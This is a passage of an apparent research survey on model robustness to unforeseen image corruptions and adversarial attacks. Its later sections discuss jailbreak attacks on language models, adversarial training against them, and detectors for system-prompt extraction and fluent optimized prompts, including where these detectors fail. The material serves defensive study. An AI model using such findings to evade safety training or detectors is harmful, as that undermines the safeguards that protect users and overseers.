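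Freezing the first layers raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.5%, and restoring the early weights raised it to 43.1%. Neither method requires knowledge of the corruption. When Yang and colleagues varied the time of freezing, the gain was slightly larger the earlier they froze the layers, and it was already present when they froze them at epoch 0, before any training. Layers with random weights cannot have learned robust features, which casts doubt on the explanation that freezing preserves such features. Robustness may instead improve because the first layers adapt less to clean pictures.

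*Suppress and Diversify* applies a related idea to individual filters, the small pattern detectors in a network's first stage:

1. In the first five epochs, the program compares the filters' responses to clean pictures with their responses to altered copies, and stores the set with the best score. The score favours stable responses and, to some extent, later epochs.
2. It keeps the half of the filters whose responses changed least.
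3. It replaces the other half with flipped, transposed or reshuffled copies of those it kept, and ordinary training continues.

This raised the same baseline from 39.2% to 42.7% on ImageNet-C and barely increased training time. The altered copies in the first step have changed contrast and added noise, both of which occur in ImageNet-C, so the method uses some knowledge of the test. However, the network does not train on these copies, and the choice of alteration mattered only moderately. A ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 32.9% to 34.9% with contrast and noise, to 34.7% with a general augmentation method and to 33.2% with colour changes.

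What replaced the weaker filters mattered even less. Copies of the stable filters with random noise added gave 35.5%, and flipped and reshuffled copies gave 35.6%. Together with the result for layers frozen before training, this suggests that much of the improvement in both papers comes from disturbing or restricting the first layers.

Both methods can be combined with augmentation. When added to AugMix on ImageNet, restoring early weights lowered the mean corruption error from 71.7% to 68.9%, and *Suppress and Diversify* lowered it from 72.8% to 68.1%. However, clean accuracy fell by 2.0 and 1.3 points respectively, and both combinations did slightly worse on the dissimilar corruptions of ImageNet-C-bar.

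### Large and varied pretraining

Developers can start from a network already trained on a very large collection of pictures instead of designing distortions. In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues tested networks on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Pretraining on about ten times as many labelled pictures lowered the error only from 63.9% to 62.8%, while DeepAugment combined with AugMix lowered it to 53.2%. Pretraining on about a billion Instagram pictures could help, but the benefit may have come from having similar pictures in the training data, since Instagram contains renditions and ImageNet deliberately excludes them.

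Large-scale pretraining has done better on corruptions than on renditions. In Mintun and colleagues' tests, the pretrained network kept over 90% of its improvement on the dissimilar corruptions, while the augmentation methods kept at most 65%. Part of the network's advantage may have come from its architecture.

The *SwordBench* results suggest that recent models need much less special preparation for the standard corruptions. But *LAION-C* found that web data contain similar corruptions, so large-scale pretraining partly works like training on unmarked examples of snow, blur and noise.

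Knowing the exact corruption also helped after general training. Fine-tuning on that corruption brought large gains on the *LAION-C* mosaics and, in Gao and colleagues' experiment, on strong blur.

These results suggest that pretraining can provide much of the benefit of broad augmentation when the pretraining data contains similar corruptions, but that developers still benefit from preparing for an unusual corruption they can foresee. The results do not cover learned generators, so it is unclear how much training on generated snow or rain would help a current vision-language model.

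The way a network is pretrained can also affect systems built on it. *Suppress and Diversify* used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet as the starting point for Mask2Former, a system that labels every pixel in a scene. Applying the filter method during pretraining raised the system's score on corrupted images of city streets from 40.8 to 47.1, where 100 would mean perfect overlap with the correct regions. Its score on clean images fell from 79.3 to 77.3. The method even helped ConvNeXt, a more recent design trained with strong augmentation, reducing its mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 53.6% to 50.7%, though its clean accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

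## Attackers who change their method

Unlike a natural corruption such as snow, an attacker can study a finished defence and choose the kind of alteration it handles worst. An unforeseen attack is an adversarial alteration of a kind that the defence was not trained against. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of online advertisers, who alter pixels in their advertisements to get past ad blockers trained only on the previous generation of ads.

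In the two-feature example, a rule that favours one sensor can be more accurate on average than equal weights when the corruption is chosen at random. But an attacker who can cause either corruption will choose the one that the rule handles worse, so equal weights are better against such an attacker.

An attacker can also choose the details of one corruption type. When Kang and colleagues optimised simulated snowflakes to fool a network, the flakes became fainter, yet they caused more errors than heavy random snowfall.

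### Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness

To judge how well a network resists an attack it has not trained on, Kang and colleagues compare it with networks that have. For an attack $A$ of size $\varepsilon$, let $\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon)$ be the best accuracy they could reach under that attack by adversarial training on $A$. The Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness (UAR) of a network $f$ adds up accuracies over six sizes:

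$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,f)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

The attack sizes range from almost harmless to the point where the specialist's accuracy drops below 25% or the pictures confuse people. Testing only a narrow range can be misleading. One network trained on a different attack seemed to resist elastic warping, which bends the picture, but failed when the warping was stronger.

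The table gives a worked example for the elastic attack on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The specialist accuracies are measured, but the other network's are invented.

| Elastic attack | Size 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best specialist | 85.9% | 83.2% | 78.1% | 75.6% | 57.0% | 22.5% | 402.3 |
| Other network | 80% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 5% | 0% | 235 |

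The network's UAR is 100 × 235/402.3, or 58.4. At each size, the specialist's accuracy minus the other network's is the aware-agnostic gap, where the knowledge in question is the type of attack. Rearranging the definition gives

$$100 - \mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\text{average gap}}{\text{average specialist accuracy}}.$$

Here the average gap is 27.9 points and the specialists average 67.1%, so the gap is 41.6% of what a defender who knows the corruption type could achieve. UAR is therefore a normalised form of the gap. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), which summarises the work, likewise explains that a UAR score near 100 means performance comparable to that of a defence with prior knowledge of the attack.

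On this scale, a single network trained on the attack itself usually scores somewhat below 100, because Kang and colleagues pick the best specialist separately for each size. An ordinary network with no defence scores above zero, because zero means no correct answers. The share of the gap recovered, used earlier for CIFAR-10-C, instead counts only the improvement over ordinary training.

### L-infinity and L2 training

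Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks on ImageNet-100 against eight attacks. The $L_\infty$ attack can change each colour value of every pixel by up to a fixed amount, on a scale of 255, while the $L_2$ attack limits the overall length of the change. They measured unforeseen robustness by averaging UAR over the six other attacks: $L_1$, elastic warping, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor noise, which adds striped patterns.

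| Training | Clean accuracy | UAR on $L_\infty$ | Mean UAR on the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| $L_\infty$, size 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| $L_\infty$, size 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| $L_\infty$, size 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| $L_\infty$, size 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| $L_\infty$, size 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| $L_2$, size 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
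| $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ together, sizes 16 and 4,800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

$L_\infty$ training with perturbations up to size 4 made the network more robust to every attack. Beyond size 8, it kept improving robustness to $L_\infty$ attacks for a while but reduced robustness to the others. A developer who tested only on $L_\infty$ attacks would choose size 16 and miss this reduction. Training with smaller perturbations had also worked better for ordinary corruptions.

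Training on $L_2$ did best among the single attacks. Its mean of 50.7 is about 43% of the way from ordinary training's 14.0 to 100, and its scores improved substantially on every attack except fog. One of the six attacks, $L_1$, also limits the total change to the pixels, so it was more like the training attack than fog or snow were. The best score on each attack came from a network that had trained on that attack, and these scores were all above 80 and often above 90.

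Adding $L_\infty$ to $L_2$ training doubled the computation and raised the mean score by only 0.2. Other combinations lowered scores. For example, a network trained only on elastic warping scored 91 against elastic warping, while one trained on both elastic warping and $L_\infty$ scored 43.

Some methods improved robustness without adversarial training. AugMix raised a ResNet-50's mean UAR from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy. Pretraining on about a billion images raised a larger network's mean UAR from 13.4 to 19.0. Both gains are small compared with those from $L_2$ training, which lowered clean accuracy by about ten points.

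### The later benchmark

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) expanded the collection to nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new, in a 2023 revision of their paper. The benchmark, ImageNet-UA, scores networks on eight of the nineteen, including snow, pixelation, overlaid wood-grain rings and coloured polygons. *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to adversarial examples, notes that using only eight saves computation, and it calls for more efficient evaluation.

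The new score is the plain average accuracy under the eight attacks at medium strength. It is no longer divided by a specialist's accuracy, so it does not measure the aware-agnostic gap, and a low score may mean either that the attacks are hard or that the network is poorly prepared. The attacked pictures are still recognisable to people, who labelled 91.2% of them correctly in a multiple-choice test, compared with 95.4% of clean pictures.

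The attacks lower accuracy by searching for harmful settings. Average accuracy was 74.1% when the attack tried 1,000 random settings per picture, and 7.2% when it followed the network's gradients instead. The next table compares several ResNet-50s on ImageNet-C and on the eight attacks with and without optimisation.

| Training | ImageNet-C mCE (lower is better) | Accuracy, not optimised | Accuracy, optimised |
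|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7% | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| AugMix | 65.7% | 59.1% | 3.5% |
| DeepAugment | 61.1% | 60.2% | 3.0% |
| $L_\infty$, size 8 | 85.1% | 40.6% | 10.0% |
| $L_2$, size 5 | 89.0% | 43.2% | 13.9% |

The ranking of the networks reverses when an attacker optimises the corruption. AugMix and DeepAugment help against random corruption but give little protection against an attacker, while adversarially trained networks do worse than ordinary ones unless the corruption is optimised. A developer who doesn't know which corruption will occur may still know whether someone will be choosing it, and the best choice among these networks depends on that. (The two versions of the paper use different units for $L_2$ sizes.)

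DINOv2, a large network pretrained without labels or adversarial training, had the highest score, 27.7%. This score may be too high because the eight scored attacks all use the benchmark's usual search method. In a separate test on $L_\infty$ attacks, DINOv2 kept 15.3% accuracy against that method and 0.0% against a stronger one.

Combining approaches looks more promising. On the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, adding PixMix to $L_\infty$ training of size 4 raised the score from 37.3% to 45.1% and clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%.

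### Training against several known attacks

A developer who can list the likely attacks can train on all of them. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, propose two ways to do it. Let $S_1,\dots,S_n$ be the sets of permitted alterations. The average strategy trains on the worst alteration of every type:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\delta \in S_i} \ell(\theta; x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

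The maximum strategy keeps only the most harmful one for each picture:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{i}\, \max_{\delta \in S_i} \ell(\theta; x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

If two attacks raise the loss on a picture to 0.2 and 1.0, the average strategy trains on both, using a loss of 0.6, while the maximum strategy trains only on the stronger attack. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) proposes a third option, a single attack that combines information from all the perturbation types as it searches for a perturbation.

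An attacker who knows the list will use whichever type works on a given picture. Tramèr and Boneh therefore report union accuracy, the share of pictures that a network classifies correctly under every attack. On CIFAR-10, with $L_\infty$ and $L_1$ attacks, the specialists reached 71.0% and 66.2% on their own attacks, so a network that matched both could have a union accuracy of at most 66.2%. The maximum strategy reached 61.1%, about five points below that limit, and the average strategy reached 59.4%. The specialists' union accuracies were only 16.4% and 53.1%, so training on the list is clearly worthwhile here.

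Tramèr and Boneh prove that some loss of performance can be unavoidable. In their example, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One strong feature usually equals $y$, and many weak features are each normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small. If there are 10,000 weak features and $\eta$ is 0.02, their sum has mean $200y$ and standard deviation 100, and its sign gives the right label 97.7% of the time.

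An $L_\infty$ attack that shifts every feature by 0.04 moves the mean of the sum to $-200y$, so a rule based on the sum is right only 2.3% of the time. The shift is far too small to reverse the strong feature, so a rule based on that feature resists the attack. An $L_1$ attack with a total budget of 2 can turn the strong feature from $+1$ to $-1$ but hardly moves the sum, so only the rule based on the sum resists it.

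No other rule avoids the problem. After the $L_\infty$ attack, an input with label $+1$ has a strong feature that is usually $+1$ and weak features that average $-0.02$. An input with label $-1$ looks the same after the $L_1$ attack. Any answer is wrong for one of the two, so the error averaged over both attacks is at least 50%. Real images are much less symmetrical, and in most of Tramèr and Boneh's experiments accuracy fell by five to ten points.

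An attacker can also go beyond the corruption types used in training by combining them. A CIFAR-10 network trained on both $L_\infty$ changes and small rotations and shifts had 65.7% union accuracy. When the attack combined a weaker version of each, accuracy fell to 56.0%. On handwritten digits, the same kind of combination lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%.

Training on several attacks can make a network seem more robust than it is. On the digits, networks trained on $L_\infty$, $L_1$ and $L_2$ attacks together learned to flatten the loss around each picture, so attacks that follow the gradient failed. Attacks that use no gradients still reduced accuracy to about 50%. Computation is also an obstacle, because it grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

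Whether this training helps against attacks outside the list depends on the method. On the CIFAR-10 version of the later benchmark, Kaufmann and colleagues tested a network trained on several $L_p$ attacks together with a learned source of noise. It scored 51.1%, compared with 39.8% for the better of two networks each trained on a single $L_p$ attack. The average and maximum strategies did badly in a harder test, which was introduced with a different kind of defence.

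### Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to replace the list of attacks with a single set containing every change that a person would not notice. Pixel distances describe this set poorly, because a picture moved slightly to one side looks almost the same but differs in many pixels.

Since nobody can compute human perception exactly, they use a network as a substitute. Let $\phi(x)$ be the network's internal signals for picture $x$, rescaled so that no layer dominates. The distance between two pictures is $d(x_1,x_2) = \|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2$, and perceptual adversarial training (PAT) solves

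$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(\tilde x,x)\le\varepsilon} \ell(\theta; \tilde x, y)\Big].$$

The network that defines $\phi$ can be separate or the classifier itself. The training program finds $\tilde x$ by raising the loss minus a penalty that applies once the distance exceeds $\varepsilon$. In a study with about 14,000 judgements, people said whether a clean picture and an altered one differed. Their answers, averaged for each type and strength of attack, had a correlation of 0.94 with the distance.

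Laidlaw and colleagues tested PAT on five attacks it had not been trained on. For ImageNet-100, the next table compares a specialist for each attack with the version of PAT in which the classifier defines the distance.

| Attack | Specialist | PAT | Aware-agnostic gap | $L_2$ training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ | 55.7% | 45.0% | 10.7 | 46.1% |
| $L_2$ | 41.0% | 37.7% | 3.3 | 41.0% |
| JPEG | 74.8% | 53.0% | 21.8 | 56.6% |
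| Spatial warping | 65.3% | 51.3% | 14.0 | 22.8% |
| Recolouring | 69.3% | 45.1% | 24.2 | 31.2% |
| **Average** | 61.2% | 46.4% | 14.8 | 39.5% |

PAT's union accuracy over the five attacks was 32.5%, while the next best method, $L_2$ training, reached 12.3%. The advantage comes from warping and recolouring, since $L_2$ training was slightly better on the other three attacks.

Laidlaw and colleagues also report a mean accuracy on unseen attacks of 46.4% for PAT and 31.5% for $L_2$ training, but these averages cover different attacks. The $L_2$ average appears to include their strongest perceptual attack, on which $L_2$ training scored 0.5%, while the PAT average does not. On the four attacks that neither network had trained on, PAT averages 48.6% and $L_2$ training averages 39.2%, so PAT's lead is about nine points instead of fifteen.

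On CIFAR-10, the same version of PAT had a union accuracy of 21.9%. The maximum strategy had about the same accuracy, 21.4%, after training on all four attacks in that test, but it took four times as long. Its accuracy on the perceptual attacks was only 8.6% for the weaker one and 1.1% for the stronger.

The strongest perceptual attack left PAT with 2.4% accuracy on ImageNet-100. PAT also lowered clean accuracy on that dataset from 89.1% to 72.6%. How unforeseen the five test attacks were is debatable, because Laidlaw and colleagues designed the broad perceptual set used in training to contain nearly all of them. A sticker on a road sign falls outside that set because people can see it. *Position* makes a similar criticism of research on unforeseen attacks, most of which covers changes that people barely notice, although visible patches and weather matter too.

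Kaufmann and colleagues' attacks are a harder test of PAT because they include visible changes such as snow and polygons. On ImageNet-100, PAT scored 26.2% and the best $L_2$ training 25.0%. (The paper's text gives the earlier best as 22.6%, but its table gives 25.0%.) Most of PAT's lead over $L_2$ training therefore disappeared when the attacks were less like those it was designed for. Adding a penalty on variation in the network's high-level features raised PAT's score to 29.5% but lowered its clean accuracy from 75.0% to 69.4%. *Position* also notes that little theory exists to predict which unforeseen attacks a given defence will resist.

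### Latent adversarial training

PAT still searches for altered pictures. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, applied the attack inside the network instead. Split a network into an early part $f$ and a later part $g$. Latent adversarial training (LAT) solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big),$$

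where $\delta_i$ changes the internal signals and leaves the input alone. Many different inputs may cause a failure through the same internal features. An attack on those features could expose the failure even if nobody has found an input that triggers it.

Casper and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for only one pass through the data and tested it on 18 attacks from the ImageNet-UA collection. They plotted accuracy under attack against clean accuracy and compared methods by the area under the curve. Latent adversarial training improved this area 68% more than ordinary adversarial training. At most of the points they checked, $L_p$ training made the network worse on the held-out attacks. This differs from Kaufmann and colleagues' results, though Casper and colleagues also found some settings in which $L_p$ training helped.

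The gains on text were less consistent. In classifying whether a passage described an injury, LAT's advantage on unseen human-written attacks was only 1.1%. LAT was better at making a seven-billion-parameter language model forget harmful text from one dataset, but no better with text from another. The method was also sensitive to the choice of layer. Casper and colleagues chose the layer partly by robust performance, so the choice may have drawn on information about the test. They did not test jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to answer requests it was trained to refuse.

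### Language models and held-out attack families

An image attack has to leave the object recognisable, but a harmful request can be worded in almost any way. The model should not produce harmful content, whatever the wording. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) observe in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that models trained to resist elaborate optimised attacks may still fail on simple rewordings.

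They trace this to two separate errors. Adversarial training looks for the worst small change around each training prompt, and does this fairly well. But a fixed set of prompts covers little of what people might write, and searching near those prompts doesn't fill the gaps. To fill them, they use a second language model to generate many varied prompts that fit a known harmful response. The model being trained then learns to refuse these prompts, with adversarial changes to its internal representation of the words. The main experiments used 1,600 generated prompts.

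Their theory bounds the remaining error. If the loss never exceeds $M$ and the generator's prompts differ from real ones by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation (the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set of prompts), averaged over harmful responses, then

$$|R_{\text{real}} - R_{\text{generated}}| \le 2M\varepsilon.$$

This is a statement about averages. If a certain kind of prompt makes up 1% of the real distribution and the generator never produces it, $\varepsilon$ can be small even if the model fails on every such prompt. An attacker who discovers this kind of prompt can use it every time.

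Hu and colleagues report that their method was considerably more robust than earlier ones in tests on 100 harmful behaviours. One of their test attacks generates prompts the same way the training did, so only the others measure robustness to unfamiliar attacks.

Even very simple safety training can help against attacks it didn't include. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models trained on plain harmful requests with no attack added. Three kinds of unseen attack succeeded much less often on these models than on models without this training. The protection was weaker against a collection of nearly 5,000 tactics, which suggests that results on a few well-known attacks can be too optimistic.

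*AttentionSwitch* (2026) compares known and unknown attacks more directly. The defence adjusts a small number of attention heads, the parts of a language model that relate words to one another. It was trained on either three families of harmful prompts or just one of them.

| Harmful prompts in training | Attacks not rejected | Harmless requests blocked | Refusals in an over-refusal test |
|---|---|---|---|
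| All three families | 3.4% | 2.3% | 10.1% |
| Plain requests only | 3.6% | 1.5% | 10.3% |
| Human-written attacks only | 1.7% | 3.0% | 11.1% |
| Machine-optimised attacks only | 2.8% | 2.0% | 11.4% |

Leaving out both kinds of attack raised the average failure rate by only 0.14 points. Training on human-written attacks alone gave a lower failure rate than training on everything, so the measured aware-agnostic gap was negative, though the model also refused slightly more harmless requests. These averages can hide a weakness against one family of attacks, and they cover only attacks that researchers already know. A new attack designed to defeat this defence could succeed more often.

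Other developers leave the model unchanged and train a separate detector to flag attacks. Results differ sharply when these detectors are tested on attack families left out of training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector for attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. Its developers left out each of four attack families in turn, and the detector missed an average of 0.02% of attacks from the missing family, with no false alarms.

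*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) reports a much worse outcome for attacks that read like normal text. The measure is F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. At the standard setting, average F1 on the missing attack was between 0.45 and 0.49, and the best alternative method scored about the same. A detector with an F1 of 0.47 might miss 53% of attacks and be wrong in 53% of its alarms.

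The two tests differ in the type of attack, the detector and the mix of prompts, so they do not show that either detector is better. Nearly perfect scores on every attack family that was left out probably mean that all four families share some feature that harmless prompts lack. An attacker who knew that feature would try to remove it. The second detector had less opportunity to learn, since its developers used the remaining attacks only to set the alarm threshold.

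Even a careful test on held-out attacks applies mainly to the model tested. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared 150 models with a billion parameters each. They took base models pretrained on 25 data mixtures, using three random seeds per mixture, and gave each base model the same safety training twice, again with different seeds. They then measured how often each model failed to refuse each prompt in a shared set of jailbreaks.

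Two models from the same pretraining run had failure rates with a correlation of 0.984 across prompts. The correlation fell to 0.811 with a different pretraining seed and to 0.779 with different data. The most effective of 91 attack templates on one model remained the most effective in 67% of pairs after new safety training alone, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run.

The correlation of 0.811 means that many prompts remain hard or easy for both models, so knowledge of past attacks is still somewhat useful. But a developer who pretrains a new version on the same data can't assume that it will have the same worst weakness as the old version. The pattern also held for models with 150 and 300 million parameters, but these are far smaller than the models most people use.

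## Adapting to an unknown corruption at test time

A developer who trains against a list of corruptions or attacks has to finish the list before the model goes into use. Once in use, the model receives unlabelled examples of the corruption it actually faces, such as pictures taken in a snowstorm. In the two-feature example, a batch of unlabelled inputs was enough to find the best rule for the corruption. Methods for real networks use such inputs to recompute the network's internal statistics, train it on a task that needs no labels, or make its answers more confident.

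### Recomputing batch-normalisation statistics

Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each feature $z$, such as the response of an edge detector, to $(z-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation. After training, the network normally keeps using $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the training set. Fog weakens edges, so the rescaled features no longer have mean 0 and variance 1, and later layers receive values outside their usual range.

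Schneider and colleagues re-estimate the mean and variance from the corrupted pictures and leave every learned weight alone. Because a few pictures give unreliable estimates, they blend the test values $\mu_t, \sigma_t^2$ with the training values $\mu_s, \sigma_s^2$:

$$\bar\mu = \mu_s + w\,(\mu_t - \mu_s), \qquad \bar\sigma^2 = \sigma_s^2 + w\,(\sigma_t^2 - \sigma_s^2), \qquad w = \frac{n}{n+N}.$$

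Here $w$ is the weight of the test values, $n$ is the number of test pictures, and $N$ acts like a count of imaginary training pictures. With $N = 16$ and $n = 8$, the test values have a weight of one third and the training values two thirds.

The table gives the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C for ResNet-50 networks. Full adaptation used 50,000 pictures with the same corruption for the ordinary network and 4,096 for the others.

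| Training | No adaptation | 8 pictures | Full adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7% | 65.0% | 62.2% |
| ANT | 63.4% | 56.1% | 53.6% |
| AugMix | 65.3% | 55.4% | 51.0% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 53.6% | 48.4% | 45.4% |

Eight pictures gave most of the benefit, and gains beyond 32 to 64 pictures were small. With $N = 16$, a single picture lowered the ordinary network's error to 71.4%. Without the training values ($N = 0$), the network needed about eight pictures to match its unadapted score. Adaptation also improved networks trained with augmentation, so it provides a benefit that broad training does not. The benchmark's standard rules do not allow such adaptation.

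The method increased error from 45.7% to 47.3% for a network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. Schneider and colleagues suggest that such pretraining already removes much of the shift in means and variances.

### Training on a self-supervised task

A self-supervised task is one whose labels a program can generate from the pictures themselves. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, use rotation. A program turns a picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network has to predict the angle. Their network has shared early layers $\theta_e$ and two branches, $\theta_m$ for the object's class and $\theta_s$ for the angle. It works as follows:

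1. Before use, train all three parts on clean labelled pictures, with the sum of the two losses.
2. When a test picture $x$ arrives, make randomly cropped and mirrored copies of it, rotate them, and adjust the shared layers to predict the angles better:

$$\min_{\theta_e}\; \ell_s(x;\theta_s,\theta_e).$$

3. Classify $x$ with the adjusted layers and the unchanged class branch.
4. Restore the original layers before the next picture.

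The standard version takes ten gradient steps per picture, then restores the model's original weights. An online version takes one step and keeps the updated weights, so it can accumulate information about a corruption that persists. On ImageNet-C at severity 5, the online version's accuracy had risen considerably after 10,000 pictures and was still rising near the end of the 50,000.

Predicting angles more accurately may not improve classification. For a simplified (convex) model, Sun and colleagues prove that the method helps when the gradients of the two losses are correlated, so that lowering one loss also lowers the other. In a test on video frames, the method helped most with dogs and ships and not at all with cars. The network must also be trained with a rotation branch from the start, so a developer can't apply the method to a network already trained without one.

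### Minimising prediction entropy

Tent, a method from 2021, needs neither a second task nor a change in training. It recomputes the batch-normalisation statistics and then adjusts the scale and shift that each of these layers applies afterwards. The adjustment reduces the average entropy of the network's answers to a batch of $B$ pictures:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{c} p_\theta(c \mid x_i)\,\log p_\theta(c \mid x_i).$$

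Entropy is low when the network is confident. With two classes, probabilities of 70% and 30% give an entropy of 0.61, while 90% and 10% give 0.33. The loss is the same whichever class is correct, so, as *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* points out, the network can become more confident in a wrong answer without correcting it. The method relies on most of the initial answers being right, or at least on pictures of the same class staying close together in the network's features.

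Most of Tent's benefit can come from recomputing the statistics. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested one network on all 75 combinations of corruption type and severity in CIFAR-10-C. Recomputing the statistics alone raised average accuracy by 12.2 points, and Tent raised it by 13.3. Tent's gain was 28.0 points on noise, 15.4 on blur, 8.4 on digital corruptions and 5.1 on weather.

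Entropy minimisation can also leave a network overconfident. *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (Eastwood, Mason and colleagues, 2021) reports that Tent raised accuracy on CIFAR-100-C from 36.4% to 66.0% but widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 19.4 to 25.7 points. Recomputing the statistics narrowed that gap to 12.5 points. Repeated passes through the same pictures seem to cause much of the overconfidence. On low-contrast pictures, Tent's gap was 14.1 points after one pass and 29.5 after several.

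### How much of the gap adaptation closes

Two studies also trained networks on the true corruption with correct labels, which gives an estimate of what full knowledge would achieve. *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation* (Mummadi, Rambach and colleagues, 2021) adapted a ResNet-50 to each ImageNet-C corruption at severity 5. Eastwood and colleagues used handwritten characters in 47 classes with 13 kinds of shift, from fog to photographic backgrounds. The last column shows what share of the gap between no adaptation and training with correct labels each study's best method closed.

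| Test | No adaptation | Entropy minimisation | Best method | True labels | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 18.0% | 46.4% | 53.1% | 65.0% | 75% |
| Characters, all shifts | 29.5% | 70.3% | 86.1% | 86.8% | 99% |
| Characters, mildest shift | 78.5% | 86.3% | 87.0% | 87.3% | 97% |
| Characters, hardest shift | 3.8% | 24.0% | 84.6% | 85.7% | 99% |

Mummadi and colleagues change Tent's loss in two ways. First, they replace entropy with a loss based on the ratio between the probability of the most likely class and that of all the others. Entropy has almost no gradient once a prediction is very confident, so uncertain and less reliable predictions dominate the later updates. The new loss keeps its gradient for confident predictions. Second, they add a diversity term that penalises the network for favouring a few classes.

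The 75% is probably an underestimate. The network with true labels was trained and tested on the same pictures, and it reached 77.0% accuracy on the brightness corruption, higher than an ordinary ResNet-50 reaches on clean pictures. But it could adjust only a small share of its parameters, and a fully trained specialist might do better.

Eastwood and colleagues' method, BUFR, stores a histogram of each feature's values on the clean training pictures. At test time, it adjusts the network until the histograms for the corrupted pictures match the stored ones, starting with the earliest layers and leaving the final classifier fixed. Means and variances contain less information than histograms and were not enough for the hardest shift, a background of sky, where recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics left accuracy at 3.7%.

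On CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, BUFR was more accurate than fine-tuning with correct labels, so the measured aware-agnostic gap was negative. Eastwood and colleagues think this is because BUFR preserves more of what the later layers had learned. However, they chose its settings using labelled corrupted images, which a developer facing an unknown corruption would not have.

Sun and colleagues compared their online method with one that had all the unlabelled test pictures during training. At severity 5 on CIFAR-10-C, the online method had an average error of 20.4%, compared with 22.6% for the other, and did better on 13 of the 15 corruptions. They suggest that the other method has to find features that work for both clean and corrupted pictures, while theirs can specialise. For simple changes in brightness and contrast, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in the Absence of Source Data* (2020) also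 reports about the same accuracy as a network trained on the true change.

Adaptation can therefore recover most of the value of knowing the corruption when many pictures share it. The 3.5-billion-picture result leaves open whether recent models still benefit. In *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, adaptation raised a CLIP model's accuracy on CIFAR-100-C at severity 5 from 35.8% to 47.4%. But this method first trains small correction modules on corrupted pictures and adjusts only their strength at test time, so it relies on more prior information about corruptions than Tent does.

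### Identifying the corruption and training for it

A developer who can retrain the model may prefer to find out what the corruption is and then simulate it on labelled pictures. Wang (2026), in *Robust Generalized Category Discovery*, does this with a system called Robust-GCD. Its task is to sort a pool of unlabelled pictures into classes, some of which have clean labelled examples and some of which are new. An unknown share of the pool has an unknown corruption. The system works in four steps:

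1. Measure the noise, sharpness, contrast, saturation and brightness of a sample of the pool, and flag the pictures that differ most from the clean labelled ones.
2. Apply 18 corruption types at five severities to the labelled pictures, and keep the eight combinations whose measurements are closest to those of the flagged pictures.
3. From these eight, choose the one whose pictures are most similar to the flagged ones in the features of a pretrained network.
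4. Train on labelled pictures with the chosen corruption. Later, add corrupted copies of the pictures that the model most confidently assigns to each new class.

To decide how many pictures to flag, the program gives each one a p-value, roughly the share of clean labelled pictures that look at least as unusual. About half of clean pictures should have a p-value above 0.5, so if only 375 of 1,000 pictures do, about 750 are clean and 250 are corrupted.

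The third step uses the maximum mean discrepancy. With $a, a'$ for simulated pictures, $b, b'$ for flagged ones and $\kappa$ for the similarity of two pictures' features, it is

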